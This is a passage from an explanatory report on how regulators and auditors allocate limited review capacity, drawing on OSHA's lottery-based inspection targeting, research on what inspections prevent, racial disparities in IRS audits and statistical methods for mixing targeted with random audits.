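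The Department of Labor OIG found that coverage depended heavily on location. The Augusta office in Maine, where workers rarely filed complaints, inspected 96 of the 115 workplaces selected for it in 2010. Houston South, which gave priority to other programmes, inspected one of 56. Twenty of the 83 offices with workplaces on the lists made no inspections under the programme, because OSHA did not require them to. The software stopped offices from choosing which workplaces to visit, but they could still decide how many.

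These local differences also kept the ranking from being fully used. About 490 of the 1,813 inspections went to secondary-list workplaces, while two-thirds of the primary list went uninspected. Each office had to finish its primary list first, so the lottery did not cause this. But an office that had finished could move on to lower-rate workplaces in its own area while higher-rate ones elsewhere were still uninspected. A national list would have avoided this, but inspectors would have had to travel long distances.

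### The rule since May 2025

OSHA ran the programme until 2014 and reinstated it in 2018. The current directive took effect on 20 May 2025 and covers workplaces outside construction with 20 or more employees. OSHA now draws up four lists:

- workplaces with high injury rates in 2023
- workplaces whose rates were at least twice the national private-sector average in 2022 and rose every year from 2021 to 2023
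- a random sample of workplaces with low reported rates, to check the data
- a random sample of workplaces that failed to send in their 2023 figures

OSHA no longer uses separate primary and secondary lists. Each office draws random batches of 5 to 50 workplaces, called cycles, from the new lists, and needs regional approval for a larger cycle. Inspectors can visit the workplaces in a cycle in any order that saves time. With limited exceptions, the office must open an inspection at every workplace in a cycle before it inspects any from a new one. Without this rule, an office could keep drawing cycles until it got convenient workplaces.

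The programme has a form of rotation built in, because offices take a workplace off the list if it has had a comprehensive safety or health inspection in the past 36 months, unless it belongs to OSHA's programme for severe violators. Software makes the workplace eligible again after 36 months. Offices can save little time through shallower visits, because inspections of listed workplaces must be comprehensive, although an office can open one as either a safety or a health inspection.

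OSHA made 652 inspections under the programme between April 2023 and December 2024, or about 32 a month. That is roughly double the rate from October 2019 to April 2022, when OSHA made 515, but only a quarter of the rate in 2010 and 2011. OSHA reports that the recent inspections found more violations per visit than its other planned inspections outside construction, and a similar number of serious ones. It concludes that the programme is an effective use of resources. The comparison supports that conclusion only weakly, because a comprehensive inspection has more chances to find minor violations than a narrow one. A count of violations also does not measure how many injuries the visit prevented, as the inspector general pointed out in 2012.

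The 2025 directive lapses after two years unless OSHA replaces it sooner. OSHA's *Directives Search*, with entries up to April 2026, lists no newer directive for the programme. OSHA may change how it ranks workplaces. Chemical Processing's *OSHA Launches Initiative to Expand Compliance Assistance for Employers* reports that the agency's head, David Keeling, wants to use predictive analytics on serious injuries and deaths, and that he complained that the national statistics the agency relies on are two years old.

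### For and against drawing lots

Choosing by lottery means that an inspector cannot spare a friend or pursue an enemy, and an employer gains nothing by lobbying the local office. The choice is also easy to defend afterwards. OSHA's offices must keep their lists and cycles, with a reason for every workplace they remove, for three years after the resulting cases become final.

US law gives OSHA another reason to choose by a fixed rule. In 1975 an OSHA inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA needs a warrant or its equivalent when an owner objects, but set a lower standard than for a criminal search.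 OSHA only has to show that the workplace meets reasonable legislative or administrative standards for an inspection, not that it will probably find a violation.

A lottery meets that test, but so do other rules. A Department of Justice filing describes a court that approved a warrant for Mosher Steel partly because OSHA's selection was random and not arbitrary. Another court accepted high injury rates as a neutral criterion. A published rule to inspect the workplaces with the highest rates first would probably pass too. *Barlow's* is therefore an argument against letting inspectors choose their targets, and it supports a lottery only indirectly.

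Neutral selection can limit an organisation's ability to act on specific information. In 1994 a federal appeals court held that OSHA could not inspect an entire plant because of one employee's complaint, according to LexPlug's *Trinity Industries, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*. The complaint did not count as a neutral basis for a full inspection, even though a complaint about faulty wiring might well indicate a badly run plant.

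Choosing targets by lottery also produces evidence about the effects of inspections. The workplaces selected resemble those not selected, so researchers have been able to measure how inspections affected injuries.

The main objection to a lottery is that it does not use information the organisation already has. The inspector general complained that random draws did not always send inspectors to the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and advised OSHA to prioritise the most dangerous ones. The audit cites eight listed workplaces that OSHA did not inspect and that later reported deaths or catastrophes. OSHA had inspected 186 others with lower injury rates than any of those eight.

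That evidence is weaker than it sounds. With more than 6,800 listed workplaces uninspected, a few serious accidents were likely under any selection rule. The eight workplaces had rates between 5.3 and 12.8, so some were near the bottom of the lists and would have been among the last inspected under a strict ranking. A lottery also wasn't always the reason a workplace went uninspected. A chlorine release exposed 173 employees at a listed Tyson Foods plant, but the area office had made no inspections under the programme.

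A lottery among flagged targets loses less when the score is worse at telling them apart. In the earlier example of injury counts distorted by chance, a workplace with eight injuries is expected to have four the next year, and one with five is expected to have three. The first workplace had 60 per cent more injuries but is expected to have only about 33 per cent more the next year, so ignoring the difference loses less than the raw counts suggest.

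The score may also measure the wrong thing. In the inspector general's data, injuries were more frequent at workplaces on the primary list, but injured workers who took time off missed more days at those on the secondary list, an average of 30 compared with 27. The auditors wanted OSHA to add figures on time missed to its ranking. OSHA replied that it had no evidence this would improve targeting.

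Where the score separates targets well, an organisation can keep the lottery and limit the loss by grouping targets into score bands and drawing at random within each, starting with the highest. OSHA's old primary and secondary lists worked this way. Their average rates in 2010 were 11.9 and 8.0, so taking the primary list first put the more dangerous group ahead, even though the order within each list was random. The current rule has a single band for high rates, so the cutoff matters more. If OSHA sets it low, the draw mixes the worst workplaces with many that are only moderately dangerous.

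### What to tell people who rely on the reviews

Whichever option an organisation chooses, some flagged targets go without a full review, at least for a time, and people who rely on the reviews may assume that every flagged target has had one. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) has explicit rules about this for internal auditors, who check an organisation's own operations and report to its board. The standards took effect on 9 January 2025, according to Protiviti's *Understanding the Global Internal Audit Standards*.

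The head of internal audit must tell the board and senior management how any limits on resources affect coverage, and must explain why if the audit plan leaves out an assurance review of a high-risk area. The head of audit must also tell them about restrictions on access and conflicting demands from important stakeholders, such as a request to replace a planned audit with advisory work. The board has to approve the plan and any significant change to it, so it cannot easily claim later that it was not told about a gap in coverage.

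The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends, in non-binding guidance, that the audit plan list the reviews auditors would do next if they had more resources. This list helps a board judge whether the audit team is too small. The Institute also recommends that the plan show what share of hours the team reserves for urgent requests.

A useful statement about the six targets would briefly say that reviewers examined A, D and E but not B, C or F. It would add that those last three are also above the threshold, carry 92 of the 195 points of risk and would take eleven more weeks to review, and that two extra weeks would have been enough for F, or five for B. If the organisation had drawn lots, it should also say that B was left out by chance, not because anyone judged it safe. If it had shortened its reviews, it should say which checks it left out.

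The standards cover internal auditors and their boards. A public inspectorate also has workers, patients or customers relying on it, and telling them everything can undermine surprise inspections. Under the old programme, OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived. Today only OSHA and the states that run their own programmes can see the lists. Publishing the names could let employers tidy up before a visit, but while the lists stay secret, employees at a flagged workplace may never learn that OSHA considered it dangerous enough to inspect.

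An inspectorate can publish how many workplaces each office flagged and how many it visited without revealing who is next. OSHA's 2025 directive gives the 652 inspections but not the number of workplaces on the lists, so readers cannot work out what share was inspected. The Department of Labor's inspector general recommended in *OSHA Needs Do More Address High Injury Rates Warehouse Workers* that OSHA update its criteria for how many workplaces to include on those lists, and still lists that recommendation as open.

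## Should reviewers go to the riskiest targets or to those where review prevents most harm?

A target's benefit of review can be much smaller than its risk score, because reviewers may be unable to prevent most of the harm. It equals the risk score, r, multiplied by s, the share of the expected harm that a review would prevent:

b = r × s.

If s were the same for every target, ranking by benefit would give the same order as ranking by risk. The two orders differ when s varies, but an organisation can use the difference only if it can tell, at least roughly, which targets have a high s.

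### Filling the ten weeks

Suppose the six invented targets have the following shares.

| Target | Risk score | Share prevented | Benefit | Reviewer-weeks | Benefit per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| B | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 4.0 |
| C | 30 | 0.8 | 24 | 4 | 6.0 |
| D | 28 | 0.5 | 14 | 2 | 7.0 |
| E | 25 | 0.6 | 15 | 3 | 5.0 |
| F | 22 | 0.5 | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |

Target A has the highest risk score, but reviewing it has the smallest benefit. Reviewers who worked in order of risk would spend all ten weeks on A and B and prevent 30 units of harm. Reviewing A, D and E, the set that covers the most risk, would prevent 39 units.

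Ranking by benefit per week puts D first, then C and F. Those three reviews take eight weeks and prevent 49 units of harm, but the remaining two weeks are too short for E. Replacing F with E takes one more week and prevents 53 units. No other set that fits in ten weeks prevents more, although C, D and E carry less total risk (83 points) than A and B (90).

Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a traveller who wants to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Let xᵢ be 1 if reviewers examine target i and 0 if they do not. The task is to

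maximise Σ bᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ K.

Six targets have only 64 possible sets, so a person can check them all. Thirty targets have more than a billion. A computer can avoid listing them by taking the targets one at a time and recording the best total so far for each number of weeks, k. When it reaches a target that takes w weeks and has benefit b, it updates each total:

new best(k) = the larger of old best(k) and b + old best(k − w).

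With 30 targets and 200 weeks, that takes about 6,000 comparisons, and many organisations could manage without it. Working down the list by benefit per week always falls short of the best total by less than the benefit of the first target that does not fit. Here that target is E, with a benefit of 15, and the shortfall is 4. An office that makes hundreds of short reviews would hardly notice the shortfall.

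The same calculation shows how much harm extra staff time would prevent. An eleventh week would make room for F alongside C, D and E, raising the most harm that review can prevent by 11 units, from 53 to 64. The tenth week adds nothing, because C, D and E need only nine, and a twelfth would also add nothing. In a larger organisation, the gain from an extra week varies less from one week to the next and roughly equals the benefit per week of the best target left out.

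The value of an extra week also depends on how the organisation chooses targets. If reviewers went in order of risk, they would finish A and B in ten weeks and could not use an eleventh, since every remaining review takes at least two weeks. A manager would have a good case for one more week only if reviewers went where review prevents most harm.

### What OSHA could have prevented

The shares in the example are inventions, but OSHA's old lottery allowed researchers to estimate real ones.

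Johnson and colleagues assembled 16,141 site-years (each being one workplace on one year's list) from the lists of 2001 to 2010. The lottery selected 6,977 of them for inspection and did not select the other 9,164. They compared the two groups' serious injuries, meaning those that caused at least one missed day of work, in the year of the lottery and the next four years. Selection reduced serious injuries by about 0.18 a year per workplace, or 3.8 per cent.

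That figure understates the effect of being inspected, because inspectors never reached some of the workplaces selected in the lottery and later visited some that were not selected. Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. The average s for OSHA was therefore about 0.09, far below the invented shares.

Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, was more cautious about the effect. In the researchers' pre-planned analysis, which covered four years instead of five, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries. The p-value was 0.07, so chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. Arnold Ventures called the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The 4 per cent figure is conservative because it does not adjust for later inspections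 of workplaces that lost the draw.

Even a small effect can justify an inspection. Johnson and colleagues put the cost to society of one serious injury at about $53,500 in 2018 dollars, including medical care and lost wages. According to Conversable Economist, an economics blog that quotes the study, each inspection yielded a social benefit of roughly $125,000, about 35 times what it cost OSHA. If each inspection prevented only 0.8 injuries, the lower figure, the benefit would still be more than ten times the cost.

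An average effect doesn't show where to send inspectors, so Johnson and colleagues also estimated the effect for different kinds of workplace. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly sorts workplaces into small groups with similar characteristics and compares selected with unselected workplaces in each group. They trained a separate model on unselected workplaces alone to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. Both models used data such as industry, size, location, past inspections and several years of injuries.

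Such models can fit chance patterns in the data. To guard against this, the researchers split their sample at random and trained the models on one half. They used the models to rank the workplaces in the other half, then measured how much selection had reduced injuries among those ranked highest. They repeated this with 250 random splits and took the median result. They then applied the models to OSHA's full lists to estimate what the agency could have achieved with the same number of inspections.

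Targeting the workplaces with the highest estimated benefit would have prevented 2.2 times as many injuries as OSHA's programme did, and targeting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many. A much simpler rule, choosing the workplaces with the highest average number of serious injuries over the previous four years, would have prevented 1.9 times as many. The published abstract rounds the best result to "as much as twice as many" and values it at up to $850 million over the decade, down from more than $1 billion in the 2019 working paper. In The Regulatory Review, the researchers put the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers.

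The four-year average therefore achieves about three-quarters of the possible improvement, and an inspector could calculate it in a spreadsheet. One reason is that four years of data contain less noise than the single year OSHA used. Another is probably that OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the alternatives count injuries and so favour large workplaces, which have more injuries to prevent. The comparison holds the number of inspections fixed, but large plants usually take longer to inspect, so the gain per reviewer-week may be smaller than the gain per inspection.

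### Risk is easier to estimate

In one test, targeting by predicted injuries did at least as well as targeting by estimated benefit. Johnson and colleagues applied both rules to the lists of 2007 to 2010, once with models trained only on the 2001 to 2006 data OSHA would have had at the time, and once with models trained on all ten years. Among workplaces the predicted-injury rule would have chosen, selection prevented 0.79 serious injuries a year in one version and 0.97 in the other. Among those the benefit rule would have chosen, it prevented 0.59 and 0.66. These results suggest that a regulator would lose little by targeting predicted injuries, though with standard errors of about 0.3, they do not show that it is the better rule.

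Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because it is a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 similar workplaces are selected for inspection. The injury model's estimate of a workplace's annual count is typically off by about 3.8 injuries, so the average for the 500 unselected workplaces would be off by about 3.8/√500, or 0.17, which is under 4 per cent of the usual count of 4.6. The effect of selection is the difference between two such averages, and its typical error is 3.8 × √(2/500), or 0.24, which is larger than the average effect of 0.18.

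Choosing targets by bad estimates of benefit can be worse than ignoring benefit altogether. Suppose the estimated shares of harm prevented were noise for all six targets, and reviewing any target would prevent half its harm. Reviewing C, D and E would then prevent 41.5 units of harm, while reviewing A and B would prevent 45.

A regulator can also check predictions of risk more easily than estimates of an inspection's benefit. It can wait a year and compare predicted with actual injuries at uninspected workplaces. When Johnson and colleagues made this comparison on held-out data, the predictions explained 68 per cent of the variation in injuries. They could not check the estimated benefit for each workplace in the same way, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection.

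A ranking by past injuries is also easier to explain to an employer who asks why they are being inspected, and judges have already accepted high injury rates as a neutral reason for inspection. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that black-box models raise concerns about transparency and fairness. Conversable Economist suggests using machine learning to find out how much targeting could improve, then looking for a simple rule that achieves most of that improvement.

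Ranking by benefit also raises a fairness problem. If A has a low share because its owner ignores findings, the rule rewards the owner by sending inspectors elsewhere and leaves A's workers in danger. The low share may instead justify a stronger measure than an ordinary review, such as a large fine or a closure order, which would have a higher s.

### Where risk is a poor guide

In other fields, the people at greatest risk have sometimes gained least from help. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. Texts and emails reminding students to renew their financial aid applications raised the share who applied on time from 37 to 43 per cent in 2017 and from 38 to 50 per cent in 2018. Targeting the students least likely to apply without a reminder, the obvious choice, did very poorly.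 The best rule put students with middling chances first and those with the lowest chances last. Reminding half the students this way would have produced about 75 per cent of the gain from reminding everyone.

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by 1.5. That raises a 50 per cent chance to 60 per cent, but a 5 per cent chance to only about 7 per cent and a 95 per cent chance to about 97 per cent. The reminder therefore has the most effect on undecided students. A warning letter might similarly help careless firms more than hopelessly disorganised ones, though this is a guess.

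In medicine, too, targeting the people at highest risk may not prevent the most harm. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) found that a programme to prevent readmissions seemed less effective for patients with higher predicted risk. This evidence is weaker than a trial's because the data are observational, and the patients who received help may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways.

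In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) looked for a general answer in five randomised trials of grants for very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but the gains varied widely among people with the same risk.

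Sharma and Wilder let their model see part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate very accurate estimates. Targeting by benefit then clearly beat targeting by risk, and it usually still won when they biased the estimates or gave extra weight to helping the worst-off. In practice, outcomes are not known in advance, and most of the trials had too little information to predict who would benefit. Sharma and Wilder conclude that poor data is the main obstacle to targeting by benefit, more than bias or a preference for helping those in greatest need.

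Athey and colleagues combined the two approaches because their direct estimates of benefit were noisy. They first predicted each student's chance of applying, which they could do well, and then used the experiment to estimate how the effect of a reminder varied with that chance. An inspectorate could likewise keep its risk scores and estimate one value of s for each of a few broad groups, such as large plants with a long record of injuries. Because there would be only a few values to estimate, each would be based on many more inspections.

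### The aim decides who gets audited

Both r and s depend on which harm the organisation counts. For a tax agency, the harm could be all unpaid tax, or only money people wrongly claim from a particular benefit. This choice can change who gets audited.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined this question for IRS audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They used about 148 million US returns for tax year 2014, some 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood.

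They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first splits each return between the groups, so a taxpayer with a 70 per cent probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line relating audits to that probability and takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 1.

The researchers matched about 2.5 million tax returns to North Carolina voter records, in which many people state their race, to see which way each method errs. Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others, so splitting returns understates the gap. Among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audited those with higher estimated probabilities more often, so the straight-line method overstates the gap. The true gap should lie between the two estimates.

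The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers, depending on the estimate. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes, and the IRS audited claimants more than four times as often as non-claimants. But this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Roughly 70 per cent came from differences among claimants, where the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

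A largely automated process with no data on race chose most of the EITC audits, so the IRS was very unlikely to be treating identical returns differently by race. The amount of underreported tax didn't explain the racial gap in audit rates either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often within every band of underreporting.

Elzayn and colleagues then used the random audits, which show the errors in each return, to simulate other selection rules. Each rule selects the same share of EITC claimants for audit, 1.45 per cent. The rates below use the method that understates the gap.

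| Rule for choosing claimants | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | not given |
| Most underreported tax, if known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Most underreported tax, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Most overclaimed credits, if known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Most overclaimed credits, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

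Aiming audits at all underreported tax, rather than only at overclaimed credits, reverses the racial disparity. The largest sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. Overclaimed credits more often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. By the lower estimate, 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns contained this error, compared with 16 per cent of others. The rules on who may claim a child fit some families badly. For example, someone who lives with an unmarried partner and helps support the partner's child may be unable to claim that child.

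The IRS's selection closely resembles the rule based on predicted credit overclaims, and public documents describe its main EITC audit programme as a search for people who do not qualify for credits. The IRS keeps its models secret, but this is good evidence that targeting credit overclaims contributed to the disparity. It was not the whole cause, because selecting returns by their true overclaims would produce a gap of only 1.1 percentage points, compared with the actual 2.0. Errors in prediction probably added to the gap, for instance because birth records for children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lacked information about the father.

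Audit costs complicate the choice. An EITC audit costs the IRS $369.70 in staff time if the return has substantial business income and $23.09 if it does not. Selecting returns by total underreporting instead would make the average audit about ten times as expensive. Elzayn and colleagues argue that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, which is a strong reason to switch if the IRS can hire more examiners.

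With a fixed number of reviewer-weeks, switching to expensive audits looks less favourable, because on the averages in the table, ten cheap credit audits would uncover more than one expensive audit would. This comparison overstates the loss from switching, because an agency making a tenth as many audits could concentrate on the very largest cases, and a mail audit about a child would miss most hidden business income. When the researchers accounted for the higher cost when selecting returns, their main pattern largely held. They still expect the IRS would have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short term.

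The agency could also move staff away from EITC claimants altogether. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) used IRS accounting data to estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing taxpayers in the top tenth by income raised more than $12, compared with $5 for those in the bottom half. But audits of the rich need examiners who work in person, and their number fell by 25 to 40 per cent between 2010 and 2019, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022).

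The IRS accepted much of the criticism. In 2023 its commissioner, Werfel, told a senator that the agency was "deeply concerned", and later that year he wrote in *Commissioner Werfel letter on audit disparity issues* that internal work had confirmed the general findings. The IRS also promised substantially fewer mail audits of the EITC and certain other credits in fiscal 2024. In the *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), a Treasury Department advisory group reported progress on the missing data about parents.

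The IRS reduced its EITC audits, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). It was also testing two new models for selecting them but had no results yet. TIGTA wanted the IRS to define its process for reducing the disparity. Fewer EITC audits should narrow the overall gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers. They would not by themselves change the ratio of those rates among EITC claimants, which depends on how the IRS chooses the remaining audits.

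Staff cuts have since undermined the plan to shift audits towards the rich. The IRS had 17,517 people in auditing and collections in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. In fiscal 2025 it opened about 43,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000, 26 per cent fewer than the year before. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reported in September that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest, and that middle-income earners were the least likely to be audited.

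## How much capacity should go to targets chosen at random?

The IRS can justify auditing few middle-income earners if few of them misreport much, but it can only know that by auditing some of them. Any organisation that reviews only its highest-scoring targets has the same problem, because it never sees the defects in other targets and so doesn't find out when a low score is wrong.

### Low scores that nobody checks

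Suppose an inspectorate believes that 30 per cent of chemical plants and 10 per cent of bakeries have serious defects, when the true rate is 20 per cent for both. It uses all 50 of its inspections on plants, finds about ten defective ones and lowers its estimate for plants to about 20 per cent. That is still double its estimate for bakeries, so it inspects plants again the next year. Its underestimate for bakeries could therefore last indefinitely. Retraining the risk score on the latest results would not help, because they include no bakeries.

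The inspectorate would also miss a rise in the defect rate among bakeries. If the rate rose to 40 per cent, visits to five random bakeries would find at least two defective ones about 66 per cent of the time. At the 10 per cent rate the inspectorate expects, that would happen only 8 per cent of the time, so finding two would be a good reason to look further.

The IRS avoids this problem by developing its statistical score from random audits alone, but this leaves out information from targeted audits. In simulations by Henderson and colleagues, models predicted better when they could also learn from non-random selections.

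### Weighting by the chance of selection

Reviewers can give targets different chances of selection, as long as every target has some chance and the reviewers know what it is.

Suppose ten of 100 targets are high-risk. Reviewers examine five of the ten, chosen at random, and find four defective. They also examine five of the other ninety, chosen at random, and find one defective. Half of the reviewed targets are defective, but 50 per cent is a poor estimate for all 100, because each high-risk target had a 1/2 chance of review and each of the others only 1/18.

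To correct for this, reviewers divide each defect they find by the target's chance of selection. Each defect in the high-risk group then counts as two, and the one in the other group counts as 18:

4 ÷ (1/2) + 1 ÷ (1/18) = 8 + 18 = 26.

The estimate is therefore 26 defective targets in 100, about half the raw rate. In general,

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the reviewed targets,

where yᵢ is 1 if target i has a defect and 0 if not, and pᵢ is its chance of selection. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average because target i enters the sum with probability pᵢ and adds yᵢ/pᵢ when it does, which averages out to yᵢ. The method fails if some targets have no chance of selection. Had reviewers examined only the ten high-risk targets, no weighting could have told them anything about the other ninety.

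This method is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. If reviewers had found no defects among the five lower-risk targets they checked, the estimate would have been 8, and if they had found two, it would have been 44. If the true number is 26, with 8 in the high-risk group and 18 in the other, the estimate would typically be off by about 16. Choosing all ten targets at random from the full 100 would reduce the typical error to about 13, but reviewers would find only 2.6 defects on average instead of five.

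A predictive model can reduce the noise in the estimate. *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation* (Chugg, Henderson and colleagues) describes an estimator that starts from the model's predictions for every target and uses the reviews only to correct them. Suppose the model predicts that a tax return understates tax by $900, and an audit finds $1,000. If the return had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, the usual method adds 50 × $1,000, or $50,000, to the estimated total. The corrected method adds 50 × $100, or $5,000, to a total that already includes the predictions. Bad predictions make the result noisier but do not bias it, as long as the chances of selection are right.

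The IRS selects returns for random audits at very unequal rates. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) reports that the agency sorted returns into 88 groups by features such as income and type of business. It set each group's selection rate by dividing the number of returns it wanted by the number it expected to receive. For tax year 2017, the rate was 1 in 138 for one group and 1 in 58,692 for another. Software then gave each incoming return a random number between 0 and 1, and selected it if the number was no higher than its group's rate. Higher-income returns were more likely to be selected, partly because there are fewer of them and partly because the IRS is more interested in them.

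### One set of audits for two purposes

Henderson and colleagues tested whether the IRS could merge its separate random and targeted audits. They used the returns that the IRS had audited at random for 2006 to 2014 as a small test population, since they already knew the audit result for every return.

In each simulated year, a method could choose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, using 500 pieces of information about each return. It learned the results only after a delay, as a real agency would, so all methods chose at random for the first two years. The researchers ran each method on 20 different subsets of the data and measured how much extra tax it found and how well it estimated the average adjustment across the whole pool.

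Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model trained on past audits predicts the adjustment for every return, r.
2. The agency can choose to audit a few returns with the highest predictions outright. It fills the remaining places by lottery.
3. A formula converts each prediction into a lottery value. One version is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r − κ))), where κ is the prediction for the last return that would make the cut if the agency simply took the highest ones. A small α makes the values nearly equal, while a large α gives most of the weight to returns with high predictions.
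4. The algorithm groups returns with similar values into bins.
5. It gives each bin a chance proportional to the average value of its returns. It can also set a minimum chance, so that it doesn't neglect any bin.
6. It draws a bin using those chances, then picks a return from that bin at random, and repeats until it has filled all the places.
7. After the audits, it weights the results by one over each return's chance of selection to estimate the average for the whole pool. It then retrains the model on all the results so far.

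Suppose an agency can audit 20 of 1,000 returns, which are divided into bins of 600, 300 and 100 with average values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The bins would get two, six and twelve audits on average. Each return in the largest bin would have about a 0.33% chance of an audit, compared with 12% in the smallest. The agency concentrates on suspicious returns but still knows every return's chance of being audited.

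The table gives the main results. Bias is how far the estimates were off on average, and spread is their standard deviation, both as a percentage of the true figure. An audit counts as "no change" if it led to an adjustment of less than $200.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a bonus for uncertainty | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
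| 90% highest predictions, 10% random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random 10% only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, best revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing a tenth of the audited returns at random, instead of choosing only those with the highest predictions, cut the bias by more than 60 per cent and revenue by about 5 per cent. The drop in revenue may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for revenue overlap for every method except fully random selection.

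The uncertainty bonus is another way to explore, because it sends auditors to returns for which parts of the model give different predictions. It hardly reduced the bias. It also led to more audits of people with high incomes, for whom the model made its largest errors, without finding more tax than choosing the returns with the highest predictions.

Adaptive Bin Sampling nearly eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied a lot. Combining bias and spread (as the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical error of about 25 per cent for its lower-spread version, compared with 19 per cent for auditing only the highest predictions, 15 per cent for fully random audits and 10 per cent for the 90/10 mix. An agency that wanted the best estimate for a single year would therefore do better with the mix and a model-based estimate.

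Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. Chance errors tend to cancel out when an agency averages estimates over several years, but a bias can persist. In practice, an agency cannot measure its bias because it does not know the true figure. US budget guidelines from 2018 required "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments, but the 2021 guidelines gave agencies more discretion.

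The simulation may also make pure targeting look safer than it is. The algorithm that selected only the returns with the highest predictions started with two years of results from randomly selected returns. Its predictions were also so noisy that many of the returns it selected resembled those in a random sample. The researchers warn that this accidental exploration might not be enough in a larger population.

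### How many random reviews are enough?

The 10 per cent share worked well in this simulation, but it is not a general rule. The precision of a simple random sample depends mainly on how many targets are in it, not on what share of all reviews they make up. If a share d of targets is defective and reviewers examine n of them at random, the estimate of d will typically be off by about

√(d(1 − d) / n).

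Suppose 20 per cent of targets are defective. An agency that makes 50,000 reviews a year could choose 1 per cent of them at random, and those 500 reviews would estimate the defect rate with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. An inspectorate that makes 50 reviews a year could choose 10 per cent at random, but those five reviews would leave a typical error of 18 points. Reducing the error to four points would take 100 random reviews, which is all its reviews for two years.

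A small organisation can combine results from several years. Five random reviews a year would give it 25 after five years, with a typical error of eight points, provided the defect rate does not change much. According to GAO, in tax year 2006 the IRS began basing its estimates on three years of audits, which let it reduce the annual sample from about 45,000 returns in 2001 to 12,800 while keeping its statistical confidence.

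Random reviews can also reveal whether any low-scoring targets are seriously defective. If 5 per cent of them are, 20 random reviews have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 60 have a 95 per cent chance. An organisation that only wants to know whether such targets exist therefore needs fewer reviews than one that wants a precise rate.

### The shrinking sample of tax returns

The IRS's random programme has become much smaller since the years that Henderson and colleagues studied. GAO gives these approximate sample sizes:

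| Tax year | Returns in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006 | 12,800 |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 a year |
| 2015 | 14,200 |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

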